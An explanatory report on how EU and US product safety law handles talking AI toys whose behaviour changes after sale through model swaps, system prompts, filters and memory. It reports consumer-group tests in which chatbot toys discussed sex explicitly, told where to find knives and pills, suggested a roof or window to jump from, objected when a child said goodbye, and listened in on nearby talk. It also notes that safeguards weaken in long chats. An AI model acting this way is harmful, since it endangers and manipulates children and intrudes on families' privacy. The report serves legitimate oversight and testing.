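# How physical product safety law handles software whose behaviour changes after sale

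## How does product safety law work, and how can a sold product's behaviour change?

Product safety law governs which goods a company may sell and what must happen when goods already sold turn out to be dangerous. It covers products as different as kettles, pacemakers and teddy bears. Most of it relies on a check before the first sale, when someone, usually the manufacturer, shows that the product meets the legal requirements. The product then counts as safe until evidence shows otherwise.

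Software complicates this arrangement because a company can change a product long after selling it. A talking toy bought in March may answer the same question differently in June, even though its hardware is unchanged. The safety check was done before the sale, so regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain (which inherited the EU's system and now runs its own version) have to decide how far to rely on that check after the software changes.

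### A talking bear in the EU system

A plush bear might have a microphone, a speaker and a Wi-Fi chip. When a child asks it something, the bear sends the recording to a server, where a language model writes a reply for the bear to read out. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation.

To sell this bear in the EU, its manufacturer has to follow the New Legislative Framework, the common template for EU product law. The European Commission, in *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), traces the template to 1985. Until then, European governments had tried to agree unanimously on detailed technical rules, which was slow. The "New Approach" of 1985 kept only the safety goals in legislation and left the technical detail to standards. Two acts of 2008 added common rules on assessment, the outside bodies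 that carry it out, and market surveillance. The law firm Cooley, in *Proposed revision of EU's New Legislative Framework for CE-marked products* (2025), counted 30 EU legal acts that follow the template, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places the EU's AI Act in the same framework.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), the Toy Safety Regulation, now sets the safety goals for toys, which are legally called essential safety requirements. It replaces a 2009 directive after a transitional period. The general requirement is that a toy must not endanger anyone's health or safety when a child uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way, bearing in mind how children behave. The specific requirements cover mechanical hazards, flammability, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity, but not what a toy may say to a child.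 For hazards that come from AI, the regulation refers manufacturers to the AI Act.

A harmonised standard turns such broad goals into tests that a laboratory can run, such as pulling on the bear's eyes with a set force to see whether they come off and could choke a toddler. A manufacturer who follows the standard is presumed to comply. The standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who uses another method must show that it is good enough.

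The manufacturer next writes a safety assessment covering the bear's hazards and a child's exposure to them. It must then show that the bear meets the legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. If the standards cover every relevant requirement and the manufacturer has applied them in full, it checks the bear itself. If standards are missing, or it has applied them only in part, it must submit the bear to a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to do such checks.

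Once the bear has passed, the manufacturer creates a digital product passport (an online compliance record that opens through a code on the toy) and puts on the CE marking. No authority awards the marking, though it looks like an official seal. *The Blue Guide* (2024), a set of slides from DG GROW, the Commission's industry department, defines it as a declaration by the manufacturer.

The bear is then placed on the market, which means it is supplied in the EU for the first time. The European Commission calls this "the most decisive point in time" for applying these laws. Each bear is placed on the market individually, rather than the model as a whole, and only once, after it has been made. Suppose new rules take effect on 1 May. If the manufacturer supplied a bear to a shop on 30 April, the shop can normally still sell it under the old rules, but an identical bear supplied on 2 May must meet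 the new ones.

From then on, public authorities can check the bear under market surveillance, which covers products already on sale. An authority can ask for the technical file, normally within 30 days. A manufacturer that doesn't provide it may have to pay for a test at a notified body. A manufacturer with reason to believe that its toy breaks the rules must fix the problem, withdraw the toy (stop it in the supply chain) or recall it (get it back from families). Authorities may also act against a toy that meets every specific requirement but is still dangerous. The European Parliament and Council wanted this power because such toys had turned up under the 2009 directive.

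### Two American systems

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission would normally regulate the bear. No official approves an ordinary consumer product before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the product meets any mandatory standards that apply, and the agency acts mainly after sale, through defect reports that companies must file by law and through recalls, most of which it negotiates with the company. The rules are stricter for children's products, which a laboratory accepted by the agency must test before sale, although the agency still does not approve them. A material change, the American term for a change that could affect compliance, requires new testing.

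Medical devices above the lowest level of risk generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can be sold. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Most devices in the lowest class, such as tongue depressors, need no application. For most in the middle class, the manufacturer applies for clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. In the highest class, which includes pacemakers, the FDA must approve the device on evidence that it is safe and effective. A significant later change can require another application, so the FDA has begun to approve plans for future changes, called predetermined change control plans, along with some devices. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes these plans as part of a wider move among health regulators away from a "static approval mindset".

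Which of the two systems applies depends largely on the product's intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer states for it. A toy bear that chats is a consumer product, but the FDA would regulate the same bear if it were sold as a treatment for childhood anxiety.

### Why the design suits finished objects

All of these systems were developed for products that are finished when they leave the factory, and they make sense for such products. The EU regulation defines a toy model as a group of toys with a uniform design, materials and manufacturing process, so one teddy bear can represent a hundred thousand in a test. If its seams hold in the laboratory, they will also hold in a nursery, and a tester can wash the bear first in case washing weakens them. An authority that doubts the result can buy the same model in a shop and repeat the test. Anyone who wanted to change the bears after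 sale would have to get hold of each one individually.

The fixed date is also fair to manufacturers, because without it any revision of a standard could make goods already in a warehouse unlawful.

Product safety law addresses some risks that arise after sale. The European Commission says the framework's market surveillance policy has shifted the balance towards an "equal emphasis on enforcement aspects" over a product's whole life, and it expects manufacturers to foresee the risks of built-in software in their first risk assessment. Under the 2025 regulation, a toy must also stay compliant throughout its foreseeable period of use. But these duties are easiest to apply if a product inspected after two years has changed only through wear since it was assessed. Two physically identical toy bears can behave differently if their sentences come from a server.

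### Six ways behaviour can change

Much of what a talking bear does is learned behaviour, which comes from a trained model rather than from rules a programmer wrote. After the bear is sold, several parties can change that behaviour at different points between the child's question and the bear's answer. It can also change without anyone deciding that it should.

| Change | Who makes it | Can the owner see it? | What alters in the object |
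|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | The manufacturer | Often, as a notice or a version number | The stored code |
| Model swap on a server | The manufacturer | Only if the manufacturer announces it | Nothing |
| Supplier's change to a model reached over the internet | The model supplier | Hardly ever; the manufacturer may miss it too | Nothing |
| New system prompt or content filter | The manufacturer, or the supplier for its own filter | Hardly ever | Nothing |
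| Memory or learning from the user | Nobody in particular; it builds up through use | In part: the behaviour, seldom the stored record | Stored data, if the memory sits in the toy |
| Drift | Nobody; the surroundings change | Only as mistakes | Nothing |

Firmware is the software on the product's own chips. The manufacturer sends out a new file, and the bear installs it and restarts. Of the ways a sold product's behaviour can change, this looks the most like a physical repair. It can also alter physical hazards, since firmware may control how loud the speaker gets or how fast the battery charges. The update leaves a version number on the device that an inspector can read. The European Commission is willing to treat updates as maintenance if they cannot affect compliance. It is a separate and harder question when an update makes a sold product a new product in law.

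A manufacturer can replace the model behind an AI teddy bear without changing anything in the bear itself. An engineer changes the setting on the manufacturer's server that names the model to call, perhaps because a newer model is cheaper or the old one is about to be withdrawn. Every bear can then answer from the new model at its next sentence, as happened with the AI teddy bear Kumma in 2025. Unlike a patch to ordinary code, which can target a single fault, a new model may change the bear's answers on any topic a child raises.

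The manufacturer often rents access to the model from a specialist company. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an AI agent runs on another company's general-purpose model, the AI Act covers the model and the system built on it separately, and their providers may be different firms with different duties. A toy that runs on a rented model involves the same division. Suppliers commonly offer a model under a dated version name, which refers to the same version until they retire it, and under a general name, which refers to the current version. A manufacturer that uses the general name has in effect agreed to changes that it will learn about afterwards, if at all. EU law makes the manufacturer of a finished product responsible for the whole product, including its components. That is reasonable for a battery or a button, which the manufacturer chose and which stays the same, but a supplier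 can keep changing a rented model after a family has bought the toy.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the server adds to the start of every conversation, such as that the bear is friendly and does not discuss weapons. Rewriting one sentence of it can change the bear's behaviour without changing the model, and so can a new setting in the content filter that screens the replies. A manufacturer's assurance that "the model has not changed" therefore does not show that the bear still behaves as it did before.

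Memory can change the bear's behaviour without the company sending out an update. The bear's software stores notes about the child (a name, a dead hamster, a fear of the dark) and uses them in later conversations. A company may also train the model itself further on what users say. Nannini and colleagues read the phrase "adaptiveness after deployment" in the AI Act's definition of an AI system as covering the build-up of memory. Memory also makes two bears from the same batch behave differently over time. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term synchronic variation for cases where copies of what seems to be the same system behave differently in different places because of local data or update schedules. This variation undermines the use of a representative specimen more directly than an update does, since a tester could at least test a fresh specimen after an update.

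Drift is a change in performance caused by a product's surroundings, and it can happen even when the software stays the same. A program that reads skin photographs may lose accuracy when clinics buy new cameras, and a filter built for last year's slang may miss this year's. Drift can therefore undermine a ban on all changes after sale, which seems the simplest remedy. Ferrario and Hatherley reject halting updates because the system may become less suited to the changing conditions in which it is used.

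They mainly discuss how such changes affect the user. They use the term "update opacity" for cases where the same input now produces a different output and the user cannot tell why. Perhaps nobody recorded the change, or the user cannot get the record in time or cannot understand it. They write largely about professionals such as clinicians, who may at least have documentation to consult, whereas a parent usually has only the toy and an app. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often this happens. They also do not want companies to announce every change, because users would then miss the few important notices among the trivial ones.

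### Market surveillance and post-market surveillance

Two similarly named activities could catch a change for the worse. Public authorities carry out the first, market surveillance, which according to DG GROW may range from a check of formal requirements to in-depth laboratory examination. The Brussels Times reported on a recent formal check in *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). Authorities checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces for details such as the name of a responsible person in the EU, and 42% fell short, a poor result for so basic a check. But an inspector could not learn from even a perfect listing for a talking toy which AI model the toy is currently using.

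The EU is preparing to revise these rules. In a written reply to the European Parliament (2026), the Commission said it plans to combine the New Legislative Framework, market surveillance and standardisation in a single European Product Act, with the market surveillance proposal due in the third quarter of 2026. In June, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) briefed members on the options, including the use of digital product passports. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft that included liability for online marketplaces, a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement. Those measures target illegal imports rather than lawful toys whose behaviour changes after sale.

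Post-market surveillance is the manufacturer's own collection and review of evidence about its products in use. Medical device makers must run a standing system for this, and the AI Act requires something similar for high-risk AI, which it calls post-market monitoring. Toy manufacturers have lighter duties. Under the 2025 regulation, they must offer a public channel for complaints, investigate those complaints and keep a register of them, and test samples of toys already on the market when the risk seems to justify it. This works well for a defect like a loose eye, which a parent can photograph and send back. A parent who overhears part of a toy's conversation with a child has much less evidence to send, and the manufacturer may first have to find out which model the toy was using at the time, since the model may have changed before the complaint arrived.

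## What happened to AI toys that were changed after sale?

The clearest record of AI toys changing after sale comes from the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a non-profit consumer group that tested some of the same toys twice, a year apart. PIRG has published a yearly survey of dangerous toys for four decades, and in November 2025 it included toys with AI chatbots for the first time. Kumma, a talking teddy bear, did so badly that its manufacturer stopped selling it for a while, and OpenAI, which made the bear's default model, suspended the manufacturer's access.

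### The tests of November 2025

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) chose four toys that cost less than $200 each. Kumma comes from FoloToy, a company in Singapore. Curio's Grok is a stuffed rocket, unrelated to the AI model of the same name. Miko 3 is a small robot on wheels with a screen for a face. The fourth toy, Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough to be worth testing.

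The researchers asked the other three toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also brought up sex, drugs and violence, and said they had to leave to see whether the toys would try to keep them talking. They asked about inappropriate topics at the start of a conversation and again in longer ones, which lasted from ten minutes to an hour. Grok and Miko 3 had an age setting, which the researchers put at 5.

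The tests included long conversations because OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. A tester who asks only a few questions may therefore never see them fail.

| | Kumma | Miko 3 | Curio's Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous objects | Gave locations for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave locations for matches and plastic bags | Gave a location for plastic bags only |
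| Sex, drugs and violence, early in a chat | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Usually referred the user to an adult | Often professed not to know and changed the subject |
| The same topics in a long chat | Discussed sex explicitly and at length | Remembered too little to hold a long chat | Kept to its limits on weapons |
| User says they are leaving | Said goodbye | Sometimes objected | Sometimes proposed another activity |

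When a researcher mentioned one sexual topic to Kumma, the bear discussed it in detail and then introduced others, including teacher-student role play. In The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*, R.J. Cross, one of the PIRG authors, said the group had needed only very basic prompts. But the researchers did raise the subject themselves, and they pressed it in the longest conversations. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way.

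The testers set no pass mark. They read the replies and judged whether a parent would object. They call the published replies "simply a sample" because the toys often answered the same question differently the next time. They consulted developmental psychologists about the method but tested no children. The results therefore show that Kumma could behave this way with a persistent adult, but not how often it would do so with a four-year-old. The tests also could not have shown that it had hurt a child.

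Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose a different model on a web page. The explicit conversations took place with GPT-4o, while the toy gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match when the researchers had selected a model from the French company Mistral. The buyer, as well as the manufacturer and the supplier, could therefore change the model, so each test result applied to Kumma with one particular model.

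### Kumma's suspension and return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the PIRG report, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. "We suspended this developer for violating our policies," OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. When asked about safeguards that fail in long conversations, OpenAI pointed to its progress with GPT-5, a newer model than the one in the bear. If GPT-5's safeguards do hold up better, changing the model could have fixed part of the problem.

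Stopping sales did not change the bears that families already owned, but OpenAI's decision to close FoloToy's account might have. Those bears presumably reached GPT-4o through that account, so closing it should have silenced them or forced FoloToy to move them to another model. A supplier that enforces its own rules can therefore change a toy it neither made nor sold, and the family may notice only that the bear has stopped talking or sounds different.

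FoloToy promised a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit across all products", Futurism reported. About a week later, its Kumma teddy bear was back on sale. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* quotes the company's description of "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules". A week is a short time to audit every product a company sells. Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) called the episode a recall but described only a suspension of sales.

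The returning bear also came with different AI models. Futurism opened the web page where owners choose a model and found two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. Futurism took this as a sign that OpenAI's suspension was already over.

### Alilo's bunny and a second set of testers

PIRG tested more toys in December 2025, including Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, a plastic rabbit for children as young as 3, with a chatbot that costs $4.99 a month. It too gave sexually explicit answers. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was investigating whether Alilo was using its models, which suggests that OpenAI had no ready list of the toys that ran on its service.

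An Alilo spokesperson told NBC News that the company was "conducting a rigorous and detailed review and verification process". NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* covered PIRG's new results and the broadcaster's own tests of five toys, including the bunny, Miko 3 and a FoloToy sunflower.

In January 2026 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, published test results for Miko 3, Curio's Grem and a toy called Bondu. Its testers used child accounts with ages from 6 to 13, and combined prepared questions with free play. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) scored the replies against the organisation's own rubric for age-appropriateness and judged 27% of them inappropriate for children, because they involved things like self-harm, drugs, risky advice or unsafe role play. It rated the overall risk "unacceptable" and advised against AI toys for children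 of 5 and under.

When a tester posing as a child asked the Miko 3 robot for a good place to jump from, it answered "Your roof or a window" and added a warning to be safe, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

The 27% comes from tests in which testers deliberately asked three toys about dangerous things, so it does not measure the share of bad replies in ordinary play. Common Sense Media also polled parents whose children use AI toys. Only 4% reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and 33% were unsure. The organisation concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report. But if 27% of everyday replies were inappropriate, each independently of the last, a parent who listened to ten would have a 96% chance of hearing at least one (1 − 0.73¹⁰), and nearly every attentive parent would have something to report. Parents' uncertainty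 explains some of the gap, and the testers' choice of questions probably explains the rest. The 27% also predates any changes the makers have made since the tests.

### Which model is in the bear?

In March 2026, PIRG signed up with five AI suppliers, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, as a developer (a customer who pays to build products on a company's AI model). Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little beyond an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

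OpenAI, Meta and xAI set a minimum age of 13 for their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets it at 18, but these limits don't seem to bind toymakers that build on the same technology. PIRG found more than two dozen toys online whose sellers advertised a leading AI model, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. At least five were advertised as using Google's Gemini, though Google forbids developers to put its AI in products for minors. OpenAI replied that its policies protecting minors apply to every developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs automatic classifiers to detect harm. These company policies are separate from a supplier's legal duties.

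FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 in March, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. OpenAI's statement contradicts Futurism's reading of the web page in November, and nobody outside the two companies has established which is right. FoloToy's claim may have been false, or the company may have opened a new account under another name, which is plausible given PIRG's own experience of signing up. Landymore also suggests that the bear may have run on one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account, although the GPT-5.1 label would still have been wrong in that case.

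A model's name on a product page or in a menu gives a parent or an inspector weak evidence of which model the server uses.

### The same toys a year later

PIRG's 2026 report covered seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the toy bear Kumma now cuts off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. A change in its safeguards is a more likely explanation than luck, because the bear had previously kept up explicit talk for up to an hour. PIRG had warned, however, that answers vary from one conversation to the next, so a few good sessions could be luck.

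This is the best evidence so far that a company can repair a talking toy's behaviour after selling it. Any changes FoloToy made on its server could also have improved bears sold before the scandal, but those bears may have missed any changes made to the bear's own software. Daily Voice does not mention whether PIRG retested the 2025 bear or bought a new one, and only a retest of the old bear would show that the repair had reached toys already in homes.

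The repair is also hard to examine. Pendley (2026) notes in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that PIRG found the earlier problems addressed but was less clear about which model produced the bear's conversations. FoloToy might have changed the model, the system prompt, the content filter or all three. Without knowing which, an outsider can't tell which later change would undo the improvement. Pendley, a trial lawyer with a clear point of view, argues in this opinion piece that a company able to make a toy safer remotely can also make an acceptable one dangerous. That risk follows from how the toys work, but PIRG's tests include no toy that passed in 2025 and failed in 2026.

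Alilo's bunny failed again. It gave sexually explicit answers and directions to batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags, and its safeguards weakened as the conversation went on. "Whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient," PIRG wrote. This implies that Alilo made a fix, but the company had announced a review, which may not have led to one. Either Alilo changed the bunny and the change didn't work, or it left the fault largely alone for eleven months. Nobody can tell which by talking to the toy, so Alilo would need to produce a record of its changes.

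Miko 3 had improved in a narrower way. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the robot was less likely than before to protest when researchers ended a conversation, and that its owner could turn the chatbot off entirely. In 2025, it had responded to one goodbye by showing a frightened face with its hands on its cheeks. Miko told Newsweek that PIRG's report had named it as the platform "with the most consistent safety guardrails", and that it beats leading general-purpose models on Miko's own internal child-safety benchmarks. The robot's milder response to goodbyes doesn't show whether it would still recommend a roof to jump from, because that answer came from Common Sense Media's tests, which used different questions.

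Some behaviour didn't change. In 2025, Curio's Grok listened to nearby conversations whenever it was switched on, and it startled the researchers by joining in. It was still listening in 2026. Curio could presumably have changed this, but a company that can update a toy may choose not to, particularly if it regards the behaviour as a feature.

The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 plush toy, had not been tested before, so its results can't show the effect of updates. They do show that Kumma's widely publicised failure had done little to protect later buyers. The panda gave researchers "a detailed 10-point list" of places in the house to find knives, explained step by step how to light a match, and became sexually explicit as its filters weakened over longer chats. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) describes a milder failure in a yeti from Ebloma, which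 said where to find batteries and plastic bags.

Amazon has since removed toys from GoLabs, Alilo, Miko and several other brands, and California and New York have passed temporary bans on selling such toys. Pendley points out that removing a toy from a website does not help a child who has been sleeping with one for six months. Whether that toy gets better or worse still depends on the company that runs its server.

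## When does an update make a sold product a new product in law?

FoloToy put its Kumma bear back on sale in November 2025 with a different choice of AI models. Had it done this in the EU, every bear sold from then on would have had to comply with EU product safety law when it was supplied. The position of bears already sold is less clear, because it depends on whether the company had made a substantial modification, a change so large that EU law treats the product as new.

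Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on a manufacturer's duties. *2022 Blue Guide*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists the duties of preparing technical documentation, drawing up a declaration of conformity and affixing a CE marking. The modifier need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. After a smaller change, the original assessment still covers the product.

### Five versions of the test

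The EU has no single definition of a substantial modification. The Commission's 2022 Blue Guide sets three conditions that must all hold for a change to count as one. First, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee. Second, the nature of the hazard must have changed, or the level of risk must have risen, in relation to the EU law that applies to the product. Third, someone must make the product available, which means supplying it in the course of business, for money or free of charge, or put it into service where the relevant law covers that step.

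Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022) points out that the 2022 edition of the Blue Guide added a separate three-point test for software. The test follows the same pattern, except that its first condition concerns the product's intended functions, type or performance. The guide has no legal force of its own, so a court could read the law differently. Another law firm's commentary, Noerr's *EU's new Blue Guide*, criticises the Commission for sometimes expanding legal definitions "under the guise of 'interpretative guidance'".

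The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation, contains a binding version for consumer products. Under Article 13, a physical or digital change is substantial if it affects safety and meets three criteria:

- the initial risk assessment did not foresee it;
- it creates a hazard, changes the nature of one or raises the level of risk;
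- consumers did not make it themselves, or have it made, for their own use.

Someone who substantially modifies a product becomes the manufacturer of the affected part, or of the entire product if the modification "has an impact on its safety". But a modification is substantial only if it has such an impact, so the rule seems to make the modifier the manufacturer of the entire product in every case. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) avoid this by limiting the modifier's duties to the modified part unless the change affects the product as a whole.

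Article 13 does not apply to toys, because the regulation exempts products with their own harmonised safety law from that group of duties. Read literally, the exemption also covers anything with Wi-Fi, since radio equipment has a harmonised law too. On that reading, Article 13's test does not apply to most connected products, even though it expressly mentions digital changes.

Article 3(23) of the AI Act covers changes that the provider (the company responsible for an AI system) did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. Such a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI, which include risk management, human oversight and accuracy, or if it alters the intended purpose that the provider had assessed. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. Recital 128, part of the Act's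 explanatory preamble, sets a lower bar than Article 3(23) by including changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

Article 3(30) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for connected products, has two similar triggers: the change must affect compliance with the act's essential cybersecurity requirements or alter the assessed intended purpose. The definition contains no exemption for foreseen changes, but recital 39 supplies one by referring to risks that the manufacturer has not considered in its risk assessment. The Commission published draft guidance in March 2026 and adopted the final text on 27 July. The guidance is not legally binding (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), but market surveillance authorities are expected to treat it as their reference point (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission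 Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

The narrowest test is in Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. A change meets it only if it is unplanned, creates a hazard or increases a risk, and makes extra protection necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the machine's safety controls. New software that makes a robot arm swing faster could meet this test, but software that makes a machine give bad advice probably could not.

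| Version | Does a foreseen change escape? | What must the change do? | Must someone supply the product again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide | Yes | Alter performance, purpose or type (for software: functions, type or performance), and change the hazard or raise the risk | Yes |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Yes | Affect safety, and change or create a hazard or raise the risk | The article has no such condition |
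| AI Act | Yes | Affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alter the intended purpose | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, through recital 39 | Affect compliance with the cybersecurity requirements, or alter the intended purpose | Not for the change to be substantial, but a new placing on the market requires it |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | Create a hazard or raise a risk that calls for new protective measures | No |

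The versions also differ on improvements. Under the Blue Guide, a change that only makes a product safer isn't substantial. The AI Act's definition requires only that the change "affects" compliance, which could include improving it. On a literal reading, a manufacturer that replaced a bad model with a better one could need a new assessment under the AI Act but not under the Blue Guide.

### One bear, five changes

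Suppose a manufacturer has assessed its bear as a toy that chats and tells stories. The bear uses one version of a rented language model, identified by its date, with a content filter set to a stated strictness. In the assessment, the manufacturer foresaw no changes except security fixes. Over the next year it makes five changes.

In December 2026, only the non-binding Blue Guide provides a test for whether an update makes a plush bear a new product. The Machinery Regulation does not apply because the bear has no moving parts, and Article 13 of the General Product Safety Regulation does not apply to toys. The AI Act's test matters only if the bear counts as high-risk AI, which for a toy depends on whether it needs third-party assessment, and EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply until 11 December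 2027.

| Change | Blue Guide | AI Act, if the bear is high-risk | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | No | No | No, unless it reroutes data or functions |
| Looser content filter | Unclear | Probably substantial | Probably not |
| Model swap | Unclear before testing | Unclear before testing | Depends on the supplier and the data flows |
| Voice calls | Substantial, if the bear is "made available" again | Probably substantial | Substantial |
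| Memory that adapts to the child | Unclear | Exempt if planned within limits, otherwise unclear | Substantial if added without an assessment of its risks |

**A security patch** that makes only minor adjustments to the code is usually not a substantial modification, even if it changes a function solely to reduce risk (Cyber Resilience Act, recital 39; European Union, 2024). The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* gives an example of a security update that is substantial. A program encrypts files on the user's device, and the manufacturer fixes a flaw by sending all the files to its server for encryption instead. A patch that moved the bear's speech recognition from a chip to a server could be substantial for the same reason. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the final guidance mentions altered data flows and new externally reachable interfaces as signs that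 an update may be substantial.

**The looser filter** may involve changing one number, perhaps because parents complained that the bear wouldn't discuss a pet's death. The bear's functions and purpose stay the same, but it will now say some things that the filter used to block. Under the Blue Guide, the added risk has to be one that the applicable law covers. Toy law's specific requirements don't cover what a toy says, so the manufacturer could argue that nothing relevant has changed. An authority could answer that the general duty to protect a child's health covers harmful advice. If the bear is high-risk AI, the manufacturer's position is weaker, because the filter is part of how the manufacturer manages risk. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the filter matters only if it also stops outsiders from manipulating the bear. Even a small change can count as substantial. The Commission's draft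 guidance gives the example of adding a "remember me" button that stores login data on the device, when the manufacturer never considered that someone might steal the data.

The law is unsettled on **the model swap**. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, discusses a similar case in which a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. CERRE concludes that the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the swap. Our hypothetical manufacturer did not anticipate one, so it must find out whether the new model affects compliance, which requires much of the testing that a new assessment would.

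The bear's cybersecurity may depend more on who supplies the model than on how the model talks. In another example from the draft guidance, a manufacturer stops managing encryption keys itself and uses a third-party service instead, and the new dependency makes the change substantial. Moving the bear to a different AI supplier, which would then receive recordings or transcripts of children, looks similar, though moving to a newer version from the same supplier looks less so. However, the act treats remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design. A rented model may therefore fall outside the product, while the manufacturer's own server, which controls where the child's words are sent, falls inside it.

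**Voice calls** turn a storytelling bear into a communication device. A stranger might be able to call the child just as relatives can, and an attacker could target the new connection. The update adds a function and a hazard, so the change is substantial unless the manufacturer assessed it at the start. There is still some doubt under the AI Act, because the calls might bypass the AI entirely. If "the AI system" means only the part that writes replies, its purpose hasn't changed.

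The bear's memory is the hardest case, because it can go on changing after the manufacturer's last update. Adding the memory creates a store of sensitive facts about a child. The draft guidance treats a new feature that keeps sensitive operational data unencrypted as a substantial change, so an unassessed store of a child's secrets would almost certainly count as one too. But the Blue Guide's software test refers to an update, and the memory later grows without one, as when the bear learns that a child fears the dark. Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the EU's AI Office, as of early 2026, on AI agents whose behaviour changes while they run. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements.

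### Is a toy at home "made available" again?

The Blue Guide's third condition suits a company that rebuilds an old machine and sells it, but it fits badly when a manufacturer changes the software in a toy bear that a family already owns. If the family bought the bear in March and the manufacturer changes it in June, the change doesn't involve supplying a bear again.

The argument for a new supply is strongest when the manufacturer sends out a file. Supplying a product for use is enough if it is done in the course of business, even for free, and the Commission's product safety guidelines count apps and other software as products. On this view, the manufacturer supplies a modified product each time a bear downloads new firmware. The argument is weaker for a model swap on a server, which leaves the bear's code unchanged.

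According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft cybersecurity guidance, a manufacturer places a software version on the market once, when it first offers that version for download or remote access. All later downloads share that date, but a substantially modified version gets a new one. The Commission's product safety guidelines, by contrast, require a separate judgement for each unit of a product. A talking toy bear is both a physical unit and a running software service, and neither set of guidelines settles which approach should apply to its safety.

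Whether an update makes a sold product new matters less while the manufacturer is still selling it. Suppose a manufacturer sells 50,000 bears before a model swap and 10,000 afterwards. The later bears are new units, so its assessment must cover them with the new model, and the same evidence would apply to the earlier 50,000. If the manufacturer stops selling the bear before swapping the model, there are no new units to assess, so whether it must reassess the bears families already own depends on the disputed reading of "made available". The AI Act avoids this problem for high-risk systems because Article 43(4) applies even if the system stays with its current user.

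### Do the rules reach the manufacturer's own updates?

Many rules on modified products apply to someone other than the original manufacturer, such as an importer who alters a kettle. Article 13 of the General Product Safety Regulation applies to a person "other than the manufacturer". The Commission's guidelines refer more broadly to modification by any person, but they describe the result as "a new product from a different manufacturer", which makes no sense if the original manufacturer sent the update. The original manufacturer must still act if its product becomes dangerous, but it has no duty under Article 13 to reassess the product first.

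The gap is smaller elsewhere. The Blue Guide places responsibility on whoever makes the change, with no exception for the original manufacturer. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a third party who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and Article 43(4) also covers changes by the original provider. The Commission's draft cybersecurity guidance states explicitly that a manufacturer's own substantial update counts as a new placing on the market. It also lets the manufacturer reuse test results for unchanged parts, which makes compliance much cheaper.

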